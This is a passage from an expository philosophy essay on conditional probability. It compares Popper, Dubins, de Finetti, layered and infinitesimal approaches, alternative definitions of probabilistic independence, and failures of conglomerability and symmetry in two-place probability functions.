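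Popper's system excludes such cases by requiring every event that contains a condition to be a condition too. This requirement may be too strong if the conditions represent evidence, since someone who could learn B can't necessarily learn only "B or C". Halpern finds that a restricted collection of conditions also excludes these cases if it has the structure of the information a player could receive in a game. Any two conditions must then be mutually exclusive, or one must contain the other, and the conditions that could follow a given condition must partition it.

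### De Finetti and Dubins

Dubins's 1975 system instead permits every event except the impossible one as a condition. For each condition B, the values P(A given B) must form a finitely additive probability function with P(B given B) = 1. The multiplication axiom must hold whenever "B and C" is possible. Such a function, called a full conditional probability, is therefore a Popper function whose only abnormal condition is the impossible event, for which Dubins leaves the values undefined.

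This system covers every condition of probability zero. Pruss (2015) notes in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities* that the axiom of choice guarantees that any unconditional probability function extends to one that covers them all. If we require only finite additivity, we can also give every set of points on a circle a probability that stays the same when the set is rotated. Vitali's set then has probability zero, so it is no longer a probability gap, and a fair coin can have probability 1/2 of landing heads given that the dart lands in it.

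In the theory that developed from de Finetti's work, a person can give conditional probabilities for any list of pairs. These probabilities have to be coherent, which in effect means that some full conditional probability agrees with them. The opinions about the four runners fail this test. The list can include "heads given that Joe tosses the coin" without including "Joe tosses the coin", so the theory handles Joe's coin better than Popper's or Dubins's system does.

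| System | Conditions | Additivity | 1/4 given 1/4 or 3/4 | Joe's coin with no probability for the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper and van Fraassen | All events, some perhaps abnormal | Finite or countable | Any value allowed | No |
| Rényi, 1970 | A bunch | Countable | No value if the whole interval is a condition | Not with finitely many outcomes |
| Rényi, 1955 | Any collection of possible events | Countable | Any value allowed | Yes |
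| Dubins | All possible events | Finite | Any value allowed | No |
| De Finetti | Any coherent list of pairs | Finite | Any value allowed | Yes |

As the election example showed, an imprecise credence still requires either a set of two-place functions or a list that omits it. So no single function in Popper's system, which Hájek favours, covers all three kinds of problem case that Hájek identifies.

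### When layers and infinitesimals give the same answers

Infinitesimals give another way to describe the two-layer die. Let d be a positive infinitesimal, and give the first layer weight 1 − d and the second weight d. "Even" then has probability d and "two" has probability d/3, so the ratio gives P(two given even) = 1/3 for any d. But "one" has probability (1 − d)/3, so "one or two" has probability 1/3, and P(two given one or two) is (d/3)/(1/3) = d. The Popper function's value is the real number nearest to d, which is 0.

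Halpern works out when such translations are possible. He compares Popper functions, layered probabilities and infinitesimal probabilities. A layered probability is a finite or infinite sequence of ordinary probability functions in which any collection of layers has a first member. Halpern calls it structured if, for each layer, some event has probability 1 in that layer and 0 in all earlier ones. The table for the die meets this condition. In Halpern's version of Popper's system, conditional probabilities are undefined for abnormal conditions.

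| What Halpern compares | Finite sample space | Infinite sample space |
|---|---|---|
| Popper functions and structured layers | Exact match | Exact match if both are countably additive, but not in general |
| Layers and infinitesimals, if we identify functions that rank all bets alike | Exact match | Every layered probability has a match, but some infinitesimal probabilities don't |
| Popper functions and infinitesimals, if we ignore infinitesimal differences between conditional probabilities | Exact match | Exact match, with or without countable additivity |

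Spohn proved the countably additive result in the first row. An example of Stalnaker's shows why countable additivity matters. In a lottery with one ticket for each whole number, let the only events be finite sets of tickets and sets that leave out finitely many tickets. Tickets in a finite set are equally probable given that set, and every ticket has probability 0 given a set that leaves out finitely many. This is a Popper function, but no sequence of layers can produce it. The first layer to give any ticket positive probability would have to give every ticket the same positive probability, and the total would exceed 1. Infinitesimals can represent this function, since each ticket can have probability d.

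The failure in infinite spaces in the second row can occur even with countable additivity. Halpern constructs an infinitesimal probability that is countably additive, in the sense he defines, but matches no layers.

The third row leaves out differences that can affect decisions. Suppose one person thinks a coin has probability 1/2 + d of landing heads and another thinks it has probability exactly 1/2. They have the same Popper function, but only the first prefers a bet on heads to an equal bet on tails. The philosopher Vann McGee, who had proved much the same result in 1994, concluded that the two approaches "amount to the same thing". Halpern disagrees because of cases like the coin example.

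These results make it harder for Hájek to reject infinitesimals for giving the wrong conditional probabilities, because any Popper function he accepts has an infinitesimal counterpart whose ratios differ from the function's values by at most an infinitesimal. But they don't resolve his complaint that nobody can say which infinitesimal is right. A Popper function for the die avoids that problem because it contains the value 1/3 without requiring anyone to choose an infinitesimal d.

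Brickhill and Horsten use their own version of the equivalence to defend Popper's axioms. They think it is immediately clear that Kolmogorov's axioms describe a kind of probability, but less clear that Popper's do. They argue that if infinitesimal probabilities make sense, so do Popper functions, which can't depart much further from our intuitions than infinitesimals do. Hájek can't easily use this defence, since he rejects infinitesimal probabilities. He would have to rely on the intuitive appeal of the axioms, which is fairly strong for the multiplication axiom. As Easwaran notes, all the major accounts of conditional credence accept that formula, even for conditions of probability zero.

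### Comparing events of probability zero

Unconditional probabilities can't tell us which of two events of probability zero is more likely. With a two-place function, we can suppose that at least one of them happens and compare their probabilities on that supposition. On this rule, A is at least as likely as B if

P(A given A or B) ≥ P(B given A or B).

For the person who saw the die land odd, "two" and "four or six" both have probability zero. Given that one of them is true, "two" has probability 1/3 and "four or six" has probability 2/3, so "four or six" is more likely.

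The same idea helps to construct the layers in Spohn's theorem. Two events A and B belong to the same layer if each has positive probability given that at least one of them happens. If A has probability 0 given that condition, it belongs to a later layer than B. Halpern proves from the multiplication axiom that this ordering is transitive, so if A is no later than B and B is no later than C, then A is no later than C.

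Some theories treat these comparisons as basic. Sklar (2022), in *Relative Probability on Finite Outcome Spaces*, starts with a function that specifies how many times as probable one outcome is as another. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities 1 − e, 2e/3 and e/3, and e shrinks to zero. In the limit, their ordinary probabilities are 1, 0 and 0, which no longer show that the second outcome was always twice as probable as the third. Sklar's function keeps that information. A Popper function can too, by assigning the second outcome probability 2/3 given that the second or third occurs.

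However, comparing the full probabilities causes a problem when the events overlap. Pruss (2020), in *Do Popper functions carry enough information*, compares the whole interval with the interval without the point 1. Given that the dart lands in the whole interval, both have probability 1, so the rule makes them equally likely. Their complements should then be equally likely too. But the complement of the whole interval is impossible, while the complement of the interval without 1 is the dart landing on 1, which the same rule makes more likely.

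One way to repair this is to say that an event is more likely than any of its proper subsets. De Finetti, Hájek and Easwaran have all suggested using such subset relations along with conditional credences. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, argues that their proposals correctly distinguish possible events from impossible ones but give wrong answers for mutually exclusive events with equal positive credence.

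The event "the dart lands below 1/2" excludes both "above 1/2" and "at or above 1/2". Conditional on its union with either one, both events in the union have probability 1/2. So "below 1/2" is as likely as "above 1/2" and also as likely as "at or above 1/2". But "above 1/2" is only part of "at or above 1/2", so it should be less likely. The combined rule therefore makes two events equally likely to a third but not to each other.

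This is a limitation of Popper functions, though not an inconsistency. They can compare two exact landing points, but they can't measure how much a single point adds to an event of positive probability. Infinitesimals can do both, which is an advantage if such fine comparisons are needed.

### What the axioms leave open

Whiting argues that Popper's system doesn't solve the problems for which philosophers recommend it. He finds no axiom in it that gives the probability that a random point on Earth is in the western hemisphere, given that it is on the equator. He then adds an axiom that he believes captures Popper's intention: if P(A given B) is 0, everything has probability 1 given "A and B". With this axiom, given that the point is on the equator, it is certain to be in the western hemisphere and also certain not to be on the equator.

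The added axiom causes this absurd result. Whiting leaves open whether the axiom already follows from Popper's axioms, but the two-layer die shows that it doesn't, because "even" has probability 0 given T, yet "two" has probability 1/3 given "even and T". Like Adams's convention, Whiting's axiom would make every condition of probability zero abnormal, which Hájek wants to avoid.

Whiting is right, however, that the axioms don't yield Hájek's answer of 1/2, and they don't yield it for the dart pair either. In an example of Halpern's, the first layer spreads probability evenly over the interval, and each later layer gives probability 1 to a single point, with all the points arranged in some order. Given that the dart lands on 1/4 or 3/4, it is then certain to land on whichever of the two comes first in the order. This function is countably additive and has no abnormal conditions except the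 impossible event, so it satisfies even the stronger requirement that Hájek needs.

Pruss makes a more general point about any two Popper functions for the same events. If we keep the first function's values for conditions to which it gives positive probability, and use the second's for the rest, the result is always another Popper function. If P(C) is positive but P(B and C) is zero, then P(B given C) is zero, so both sides of the multiplication axiom are zero whichever function supplies P(A given B and C). If P(C) is zero, all the values in the axiom come from the second function.

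For example, the person who saw the odd die could take the second layer from someone who thinks a six much more likely than a two or a four. Pruss concludes that the two parts have no logical connection.

This supports Hájek's claim that unconditional probabilities don't determine conditional ones. But it also means the axioms barely connect a person's opinions about ordinary events with their opinions about events of probability zero. As with the dart pair, this is more worrying for chances than for credences.

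### Starting from a plausibility ordering

Mečíř (2019), in *Foundations for conditional probability*, agrees with Hájek that the ratio is inadequate, but begins with comparisons instead of conditional probabilities. The things compared are quantities whose values depend on how the world turns out, which we can think of as payments. An event is then a payment of £1 if it happens and nothing otherwise. "Y is at least as plausible as X" is a relation between such quantities that has four properties:

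- Every event is at least as plausible as 0.
- If X and Y are each at least as plausible as 0, so is their sum.
- If X is at least as plausible as 0, so is X multiplied by any non-negative number.
- Y is at least as plausible as X exactly when Y − X is at least as plausible as 0.

To compare two payments given C, we set each to zero if C doesn't happen and compare the results. The probability of A given C is the number x such that, for every positive number e, A minus x lies between −e and e in the ordering given C. If no such x exists, the probability is undefined. Mečíř derives the addition and multiplication rules whenever their terms are defined.

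The ordering must also be regular, which here means that every possible event is strictly more plausible than 0. A possible event can still have probability zero, because it may be less plausible than every positive sum of money. P(C given C) is then 1 for every possible C, whether P(C) is positive, zero or undefined.

Joe's coin fits this approach well. Suppose a person's only opinion is that "Joe tosses heads" and "Joe tosses tails" are equally plausible. Subtracting half the payment for a toss from the payment for heads leaves 50p if the coin lands heads, −50p if it lands tails and nothing if Joe doesn't toss it. This is half the difference between two equally plausible payments, so it is exactly as plausible as 0, and the probability of heads given a toss is 1/2. But the ordering doesn't determine whether a toss is more or less plausible than, say, 30p, so the toss has no probability.

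For the election, we can add that a win for the party is at least as plausible as 40p and at most as plausible as 60p. The ordering then gives no precise probability for a win, but the probability that a fair coin lands heads given a win can still be 1/2. For the die, "even" can be less plausible than every positive sum while "two", "four" and "six" are equally plausible. This makes P(even) zero and P(two given even) 1/3. A single ordering can therefore represent zeros, imprecision and gaps together, which a single Popper function can't do.

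It also avoids Pruss's problem with complements. Subtracting the interval without the point 1 from the whole interval leaves a payment for landing on 1, which is strictly more plausible than 0, so the whole interval is more plausible than the interval without 1. Subtracting their complements in the opposite order leaves the same payment, so the complements are ranked in the opposite order. But a regular ordering, like a regular infinitesimal probability, can't always treat a set and its rotated copy as equally plausible.

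Mečíř proves that a list of conditional probabilities is coherent, in a sense he defines, exactly when it can be extended to one produced by a regular ordering. Kolmogorov's unconditional probabilities meet this test, and so do two-place functions that obey the usual rules. The theory therefore allows every coherent assignment that the other systems allow.

If this approach is right, Hájek has shown that unconditional probability is not basic, but not that conditional probability is. He could reply that the comparisons are implicitly conditional. Both payments for Joe's coin are zero unless he tosses it, so comparing them is much like supposing that he does and asking which result is more likely. Levi's coin makes this reply more persuasive, because the ordering has the same problem as infinitesimals, which is that the natural reason for choosing the right comparison is the conditional probability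 of 0.7 itself.

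## What changes for probabilistic independence

Two events are independent, roughly, if supposing one of them leaves the probability of the other unchanged. A fair die shows an even number with probability 1/2, and this is still 1/2 given that the number is less than three. The usual test for independence is factorization:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

For the die, this is 1/6 = 1/2 × 1/3. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Independence* calls independence one of the most important notions in probability theory and a common premise since the subject began. In *Declarations of independence* (2014), the philosopher Branden Fitelson and Hájek argue that anyone who gives up the ratio formula should give up the factorization test too, even though the test contains only unconditional probabilities.

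### Events independent of themselves

An event with probability zero, such as the dart's landing on 1/4, passes this test with every event, including itself. So does any event B with probability 1, because P(A and B) then equals P(A) for every event A.

Fitelson and Hájek treat factorization, like the ratio, as an analysis of a concept people already had. On their account, A is independent of B if whether B occurs makes no difference to A's probability. They accept that an event with probability 1 is independent of itself, since its probability has "nowhere higher to move". But supposing that the dart lands on 1/4 raises the probability that it lands there from 0 to 1, the largest change possible, so by their standard this event should be as dependent on itself as any event could be.

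Another of their examples is harder to dismiss than an event's independence from itself, which one could say nobody needs to ask about. A machine makes coins whose chances of landing heads are evenly distributed between 0 and 1, as with Levi's coin. The probability of heads is 1/2, but it is 0.9 given that the chance is exactly 0.9. Yet "the chance is exactly 0.9" is independent of heads under the factorization definition, because it has probability 0.

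The condition can also be a range of values rather than an exact one. In *Null Events and Stochastical Independence*, Coletti and Scozzafava (1998) made a similar complaint using the first digits of numbers in large collections of data. About 30% of these numbers begin with 1. If changing the units makes no difference to the probabilities, the ranges from 1 to 2, from 10 to 20, from 100 to 200 and so on must be equally probable. Since there are infinitely many of these ranges, each has probability 0, which requires giving up countable additivity. So "the number is at least 1,000 and below 2,000" is independent of "the number begins with 1" by the factorization test, even though the first entails the second.

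### Independence in one direction

When P(A) and P(B) are both strictly between 0 and 1, factorization is equivalent to each of these formulas:

- P(A given B) = P(A)
- P(B given A) = P(B)
- P(A given B) = P(A given not-B)
- P(B given A) = P(B given not-A)

Fitelson and Hájek mention a textbook that lists sixteen such "equivalent" formulas without adding that the conditional probabilities must be defined.

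Let A be the event that the dart lands in the left half of the interval, and B the event that it lands exactly on 1/4. Supposing A makes no difference to the probability of B:

P(B given A) = 0 / (1/2) = 0 = P(B).

But B entails A, so if we allow conditions with probability zero,

P(A given B) = 1, whereas P(A) = 1/2.

Comparing the probabilities given each event and given its negation leads to the same result. P(B given A) and P(B given not-A) are both 0, so B is independent of A. P(A given B) is 1 but P(A given not-B) is 1/2, so A is not independent of B. On the ratio account, P(A given B) is undefined, so the two formulas that use it give no answer. By the other two, as by factorization, the events are independent.

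The example requires only that an event has probability 1 given something that entails it, whereas the dart pair relied on a disputed judgment of symmetry.

Fitelson and Hájek conclude that we have to specify a direction when we call events independent. They compare this to causation. A person's survival depends on the distribution of air molecules around them, but not the other way around.

The comparison isn't very convincing, because landing in the left half (A) does seem relevant to landing on the point 1/4 (B). Suppose B has probability 1/2 given that the dart lands on either 1/4 or 3/4. Given that it also lands in the left half, the probability of B rises to 1. A Popper function can contain both of these values. The equation P(B given A) = P(B) holds despite this connection only because both sides are 0. If B instead had an infinitesimal probability d, then P(B given A) would be d/(1/2)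 = 2d, and each event would depend on the other.

### Rival definitions

Fitelson and Hájek consider two replacements for factorization. On the first, A is independent of B if P(A given B) = P(A). On the second, A is independent of B if P(A given B) = P(A given not-B). They prefer both to factorization but don't choose between them.

The second definition is stricter. P(A) is a weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not-B), with weights P(B) and P(not-B). If the two conditional probabilities are equal, P(A) equals them too, so the first definition is also satisfied. The first definition implies factorization by the product rule.

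The two definitions disagree only when P(B) is 1, because P(A given not-B) then has no effect on P(A). For example, the left half has probability 1/2 both unconditionally and given that the dart misses 1/4. So on the first definition, the left half is independent of the dart's missing 1/4, but not of its hitting 1/4. The second definition treats B and not-B alike, so it makes the left half dependent on both. Fitelson and Hájek suggest that the first definition may capture whether the information that B is true would change A's probability, and the second whether the answer to the question "B or not-B?" would matter.

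Neither definition is symmetric. In *Independence (Probabilistic) and Independence (Logical)*, Miller (2018) objects that Fitelson and Hájek call their approach "Popperian" but overlook a symmetric definition that Popper published in 1994. Popper's definition requires the second formula to hold for A given B, for not-A given B, for B given A and for not-B given A. For events that could either happen or not, this usually means that the second formula must hold in both directions. The extra clauses ensure that necessary truths and contradictions are not independent of anything. Miller points out that on this definition no event is independent of itself or of its negation.

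Popper still wanted some statements with probability 1 to be independent, such as "There exists a white raven" and "There exists a golden mountain". His definition allows this, but Miller notes that it also allows an event to be independent of one it entails. For instance, "the dart lands on 1/4" entails "the dart misses 3/4". The first has probability 0 whether or not the dart misses 3/4, and the second has probability 1 whether or not the dart lands on 1/4, so they are independent.

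Coletti and Scozzafava's definition excludes such cases. They start from the second formula and add that if both of its terms are 0, B must have a probability strictly between 0 and 1 given A. If both terms are 1, B must have such a probability given not-A. "The dart misses 3/4" has probability 1 given that the dart lands on 1/4, so the definition makes the two events dependent. Coletti and Scozzafava prove that two events can be independent in their sense only if neither event, nor its negation, settles whether the other happens.

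But this requirement is too strict for two unrelated darts. Given that the first lands on 1/4, the probability that the second also lands there is still 0, so the definition makes the two landings dependent. Coletti and Scozzafava prove more generally that two events can't be independent in both directions if each has probability 0 or 1. They count this as a remaining inconsistency and say they are looking for a better definition.

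The table compares the five definitions of independence for events that could either happen or not, and whose conditional probabilities add up in the usual way. For such events, replacing A with not-A preserves independence under all five definitions.

| Definition | Symmetric | B replaceable by not-B | "Lands on 1/4" and "lands in the left half" | "Lands on 1/4" and "misses 3/4" | Two unrelated darts, each landing on 1/4 |
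|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorization | Yes | Yes | Independent | Independent | Independent |
| P(A given B) = P(A) | No | No | Independent in one direction | Independent | Independent |
| P(A given B) = P(A given not-B) | No | Yes | Independent in one direction | Independent | Independent |
| Popper, 1994 | Yes | Yes | Dependent | Independent | Independent |
| Coletti and Scozzafava | No | Yes | Dependent | Dependent | Dependent |

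If entailment should count as dependence, the three pairs should be classified as dependent, dependent and independent, in that order, and none of the definitions gives all three answers. Fitelson and Hájek might accept "independent" for the middle pair, since they are willing to make an exception for events with probability 1. But each of their definitions gets only one direction right for the first pair.

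The factorization formula gives all three answers if each landing point has infinitesimal probability d. For the first pair, P(A and B) is d, but P(A) × P(B) is d/2. For the second pair, the values are d and d(1 − d). For the unrelated darts, both are d². So the trouble may come from using real numbers to measure very improbable events rather than from the formula. Hájek can't use this solution because he rejects infinitesimal probabilities.

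### Factorization as a technical notion

A defender of the factorization definition can say that "independent" is a technical term in mathematics, and that this definition does what mathematicians need. It extends easily to many events by requiring the product rule for every two of them, every three, and so on. We use this to calculate that ten fair tosses all land heads with probability 1/2¹⁰, and such calculations lead to limit theorems like the law of large numbers. These theorems usually state that something happens with probability 1, so they already allow exceptions with probability zero. Fitelson and Hájek acknowledge that factorization generalizes well and that their own definitions don't extend as simply to three or more events.

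Mathematicians use self-independence in a standard proof of Kolmogorov's result that every tail event has probability 0 or 1. The proof shows that a tail event A is independent of every event about finitely many tosses. Such events can approximate A as closely as we like, so A must also be independent of itself. Then P(A) = P(A) × P(A), and only 0 and 1 satisfy this equation. Fitelson and Hájek could keep the proof by using the equation without calling it independence, but the example shows that the property they find absurd isn't just an oversight.

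Factorization also lets us combine separate descriptions into one. If A and B are independent, P(A) and P(B) determine the probability of every combination of them. According to Wheeler and Cozman, no known definition of independence lets us combine descriptions this way when conditional probability is primitive. Even if their two coins, which can land on edge, were unrelated, a full description of each wouldn't tell us which is more likely to be on edge, given that exactly one is.

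Fitelson and Hájek anticipate the objection that their theory is more complicated. They reply that it would be much simpler to say everything is made of water than to accept modern chemistry, but that is no reason to do so. This is a fair answer if factorization is meant to capture the ordinary idea that one thing is irrelevant to another, but it doesn't answer someone who uses "independence" only as a name for the equation. This technical reading is easier to defend for factorization than for the ratio, because a mathematician who proves a limit theorem with factorization needs no other notion of independence. The ratio gives no guidance to someone who learns that an event of probability zero has occurred.

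Among the papers PhilArchive lists as citing Fitelson and Hájek's paper, Alexander Meehan's *You say you want a revolution* (2021) replies to it most directly. Meehan argues that Kolmogorov's general definition of conditional probability can express the stronger kind of independence they want. He would keep factorization as a second, slightly weaker notion with a different theoretical role.

The machine's coins suggest why this might work. Factorization can't show that heads depends on the chance being exactly 0.9, but it does show that heads depends on the chance in general. The probability that the chance is above 1/2 and the coin lands heads is the integral of p from 1/2 to 1, which is 3/8. If the two were independent, it would be 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Kolmogorov's general definition, applied to the partition into exact chances, allows the natural value of 0.9 for heads given a chance of 0.9.

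Fitelson and Hájek reply in advance that Kolmogorov's definition sometimes gives an event probability 0 given itself, which would again make the event independent of itself. This reply is weaker if, as Easwaran argues, such cases don't arise for partitions that people can grasp. A more general difficulty is that the integral equation doesn't fix the probability of heads given any single value of the chance, so it doesn't by itself make heads depend on the chance being exactly 0.9.

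### How much depends on rejecting the ratio

Part of the complaint about factorization doesn't involve conditional probability. If A entails B and both have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, then P(A and B) equals P(A), which is greater than P(A) × P(B), so A and B are dependent. Even if one accepts the ratio formula, it is odd that this dependence disappears when P(A) is 0.

Defenders of the factorization test can also remove the oddity easily, by applying the test only to events with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Fitelson and Hájek give an example in which every event meets this condition but the problem remains. Suppose we know that a coin from the machine has a chance of heads of at least 1/2, which makes the probability of heads 3/4. If we then learn that the chance is also at most 1/2, it must be exactly 1/2, and the probability of heads falls to 1/2. Yet given the first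 piece of information, the second has probability 0, so heads and the second piece of information pass the factorization test for independence. Defenders would have to extend the restriction to probabilities given the background information, which seems a natural step.

With these restrictions, factorization no longer gives wrong results for events with probability zero, because it no longer applies to them. To show that this is a fault, Fitelson and Hájek need to say that heads depends on the chance being exactly 0.9. That requires heads to have a probability given a condition of probability zero, which a defender of the ratio definition denies. So this part of their case depends on the earlier case against the ratio definition and can't be used to support it.

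## What two-place conditional probabilities give up

Kolmogorov's definition gave the polar region three different probabilities given a single great circle, depending on which family of circles we used. Popper's and Dubins's systems allow only one value for each pair of events. That fits the way people talk about suppositions, but it means that for some partitions, the probability of A will lie outside the range of A's probabilities given the members, so conglomerability fails.

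### De Finetti's lottery

The lottery again has one ticket for each whole number, now starting from 0. Every ticket is equally likely to win and so has probability 0. De Finetti accepted such lotteries and was also the first to notice that conglomerability can fail.

Let E be the event that the winning number is even. Intuitively, P(E) is 1/2. Now suppose the organiser sorts the tickets into groups of three:

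{1, 0, 2}, {3, 4, 6}, {5, 8, 10}, and in general {2i + 1, 4i, 4i + 2}.

Each group consists of the next odd number and the next two even numbers, so every ticket belongs to exactly one group. Given that the winning ticket is in a particular group, the group's three tickets are equally likely to be the winner, and two of them are even. So P(E given the group) is 2/3 for every group, although P(E) is 1/2.

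The value 2/3 depends only on how we sort the tickets. Grouping one even number with two odd ones gives 1/3, and grouping 999 even numbers with one odd one gives 0.999.

Easwaran describes a case in which no choice of P(E) avoids the problem. Suppose there are two independent lotteries of this kind, and E is now the event that the first winning number is greater than the second. Given any particular first number, only finitely many second numbers are smaller, so E has conditional probability 0. Given any particular second number, only finitely many first numbers are less than or equal to it, so E has conditional probability 1. Whatever value we choose for P(E), conglomerability fails for at least one of the two partitions.

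### How general the failure is

Bruce Hill and David Lane proved in 1985 that conglomerability and countable additivity are equivalent when there are countably many outcomes. Their construction generalises the groups of three. If an event and its complement both have positive probability, we can often build each group from one outcome outside the event and enough outcomes inside it to raise the event's probability by some fixed amount. If that doesn't work, we can usually lower its probability by doing the reverse. The hard part of the proof deals with the cases where neither works.

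A year earlier, Schervish and Seidenfeld, with Joseph Kadane, had proved the slightly more general result that every probability function that is finitely but not countably additive has conditional probabilities that fail to be conglomerable in some countable partition. They also showed how large the failure can be. Any finitely additive probability is a weighted average of a countably additive one and one with no countably additive part, and the gap between P(A) and the range of A's conditional probabilities across a partition can't exceed the weight of the second component. In de Finetti's lottery this weight is 1, and the gap can come close to 1. For example, multiples of 1,000 have probability 1/1,000, but if we divide the tickets into groups that each contain 999 of these multiples and one other ticket, their probability is 0.999 given any group.

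The problem remains even if we require countable additivity. The dart's distribution is countably additive, but additivity still fails over the uncountably many points where the dart can land. *Nonconglomerability for Countably Additive Measures That Are Not κ-Additive* (2016) extends the earlier theorem to such cases. If additivity fails at some uncountable size of infinity κ, then the conditional probabilities fail to be conglomerable in some partition with at most κ members. The proof assumes that there are enough measurable sets and that κ isn't "weakly inaccessible", a kind of infinity so large that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove it exists.

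We could avoid all these failures by requiring additivity for partitions of every size. But Easwaran points out that all the probability would then have to belong to countably many outcomes, which rules out the evenly distributed dart. He concludes that we must either accept failures of conglomerability or let conditional probability depend on a partition. Popper's original system seems to avoid this choice only because its sentences are finite. Without infinite disjunctions, we can't state the general requirement in it.

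A two-place function can still satisfy conglomerability in a partition we care about. Dubins (1975) proved in *Finitely Additive Conditional Probabilities, Conglomerability and Disintegrations* that if conditional probabilities average correctly over one partition, we can extend them to a function that covers every possible condition. On the sphere, for example, we could adopt Kolmogorov's values for the parallels and accept failures elsewhere. This doesn't help with the lottery, because the tickets' equal chances already determine the probabilities given each group of three.

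### Arguments for conglomerability

Suppose the organiser is about to announce which group contains the winning ticket. Someone whose credence in "even" is 1/2 knows that it will rise to 2/3 whatever the organiser announces. If they trust that future credence, it is hard to see why they should wait to adopt it. In a blog post, Pruss (2012) recalls once thinking that intuition supported finite additivity and unrestricted additivity, but not stopping at countable additivity. He changed his mind when he learned about failures of conglomerability.

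The person can also lose money. Before the announcement, they think 50p is a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if the number is even, so a bookmaker buys one from them at that price. After the announcement, they think about 67p is fair, and the bookmaker sells them an identical bet at the new price. The two bets cancel out, and the person has lost 17p whichever ticket wins. Easwaran reports that Rescorla gave a complete version of this argument in 2018 and also proved a converse, that anyone who satisfies conglomerability is safe from this sort of Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees a loss).

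Even without a bookmaker, the person should sometimes pay to stay ignorant. Suppose that after the announcement they can buy, for 40p, a bet that pays £1 if the number is odd. They now value this bet at 50p, but they know that after hearing the announcement they will value it at 33p and turn it down. So they should be willing to pay up to 10p not to hear the announcement.

A further argument treats credences as attempts to be accurate. Easwaran proved in 2013 that a plan for updating on a partition maximises expected accuracy exactly when it satisfies conglomerability in that partition. We can see the problem in the lottery by measuring inaccuracy as the squared distance between a credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 or 0. Keeping a credence of 1/2 in "even" gives an inaccuracy of 1/4 in either case. Moving to 2/3 gives 1/9 if the number is even and 4/9 if it is odd, so before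 the announcement the expected inaccuracy is

1/2 × 1/9 + 1/2 × 4/9 = 5/18, or about 0.28.

The person therefore expects the plan to make them less accurate. But given any one group, a credence of 2/3 has an expected inaccuracy of 2/3 × 1/9 + 1/3 × 4/9 = 2/9, or about 0.22, which is lower than 1/4. The expected inaccuracies fail to be conglomerable, just as the probabilities do. The accuracy argument is therefore less independent than it looks, since someone who accepts the failure for probabilities will expect it here too.

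Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence also causes trouble. It sets the new credence in "even" to an average of the conditional credences in "even" given each group, weighted by the groups' new probabilities. Those conditional credences are all 2/3, so any sensible average of them is 2/3. An experience that left every group's probability unchanged would therefore raise the credence in "even" from 1/2 to 2/3. Someone who gives up conglomerability needs a different rule for infinite partitions.

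### Accepting the failures

Easwaran admits that none of these arguments is decisive. One can deny that Dutch books or expected accuracy tell us what to believe, or decide that Jeffrey's rule is wrong. He also thinks the problems may be less serious for chances than for credences. Meehan and Zhang constructed a Dutch book against people who follow Kolmogorov's definition, so the danger isn't unique to two-place functions. However, their Dutch book relied on solutions that give a condition probability 0 given itself, which Easwaran thinks we can avoid by choosing the right algebra.

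People who accept failures of conglomerability also resist his separate argument for countable additivity. Its main premise is the "comparative principle", which *Conglomerability, disintegrability and the comparative principle* proves is strictly stronger than conglomerability. The argument should therefore have little force for anyone who has given up conglomerability.

Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle*, raise two concerns about requiring countable additivity. The first is that in some settings no countably additive probability exists, although finitely additive ones do. The second is that the reasons for countable additivity equally support complete additivity, which requires any measurable union of probability-zero events to have probability zero, however many events there are, and so would rule out the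 evenly distributed dart.

The second concern is serious for anyone who wants both a two-place function and conglomerability in every partition. Kolmogorov's defenders can answer it by letting conditional probabilities vary with the partition, which preserves conglomerability without requiring more than countable additivity. But this answer doesn't clearly extend to de Finetti's lottery, because Easwaran notes that every proof he knows of the existence of suitable partition-relative probabilities assumes countable additivity.

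The sphere is harder to dismiss than the lottery, because its unconditional distribution is just ordinary area, while the lottery could be rejected as a process that nobody could carry out. Someone on Hájek's side might instead separate supposing from learning. They could give the polar region probability 1/3 on the supposition that the point is on G, and still use 0.134 after an instrument has measured the point's longitude. That is reasonable, but it means that people can no longer use the two-place function to update on "the point is on G", and updating is the most familiar use of conditional probability.

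### Symmetries that two-place functions can't keep

Hájek appeals to symmetry to support several of his judgments. Pruss (2020), in *Non-Classical Probabilities Invariant Under Symmetries [corrected]*, asks when a two-place function can keep a symmetry while covering every nonempty set of outcomes. To keep the symmetry, the function must make A and a moved copy of A equally probable given any B that contains both. For the dart, sliding the point 1/4 along by 1/2 gives 3/4, so each point has probability 1/2 given that the dart lands on one of them.

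Pruss proves that such a function exists exactly when no set of outcomes is "paradoxical". A non-empty set is paradoxical if it has two separate parts, each of which we can cut into finitely many pieces and rearrange, using the symmetries, into the whole set. Conditional on a paradoxical set, each part would need probability 1, so the whole set would need probability at least 2, which is impossible.

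Suppose, for example, that a series of coin tosses has no beginning and no end, and that the probabilities stay the same if all the results are shifted along by one toss or the result of a single toss is reversed. Let E be the event that every toss from the second onwards lands heads. E has two parts, one in which toss 1 also lands heads and one in which it lands tails. Shifting the heads part along by one gives the whole of E. Reversing toss 1 turns the tails part into the heads part, and a shift then gives the whole of E. So E is paradoxical, and no two-place function can keep both symmetries, although a two-place function can keep either one alone.

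In *Popper functions and infinite sequences*, Pruss (2013) found a similar conflict using reflections, which reverse the order of the tosses. One reflection swaps "heads on every toss up to 0" with "heads from toss 1 onwards", and another swaps it with "heads from toss 2 onwards". "Heads from toss 1 onwards" and "heads from toss 2 onwards" must then be equally probable. But the first entails the second, so given that every toss from 2 onwards lands heads, toss 1 would be certain to land heads, when its probability should be 1/2.

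| Outcomes and symmetries in Pruss's results | Two-place function for all conditions | Infinitesimal probabilities that obey regularity |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery on all positive and negative whole numbers, shifts | Yes | No |
| The same lottery, any rearrangement of the tickets | No | No |
| Infinitely many coin tosses, reversing any chosen results | Yes | Yes |
| Coin tosses without beginning or end, shifts | Yes | No |
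| The same tosses, shifts and finitely many reversals | No | No |
| Dart on an interval, sliding | Yes | No |
| Spinner on a circle, rotations | Yes | No |
| Dart on a square, sliding and turning | No | No |
| Point on the surface of a sphere, rotations | No | No |

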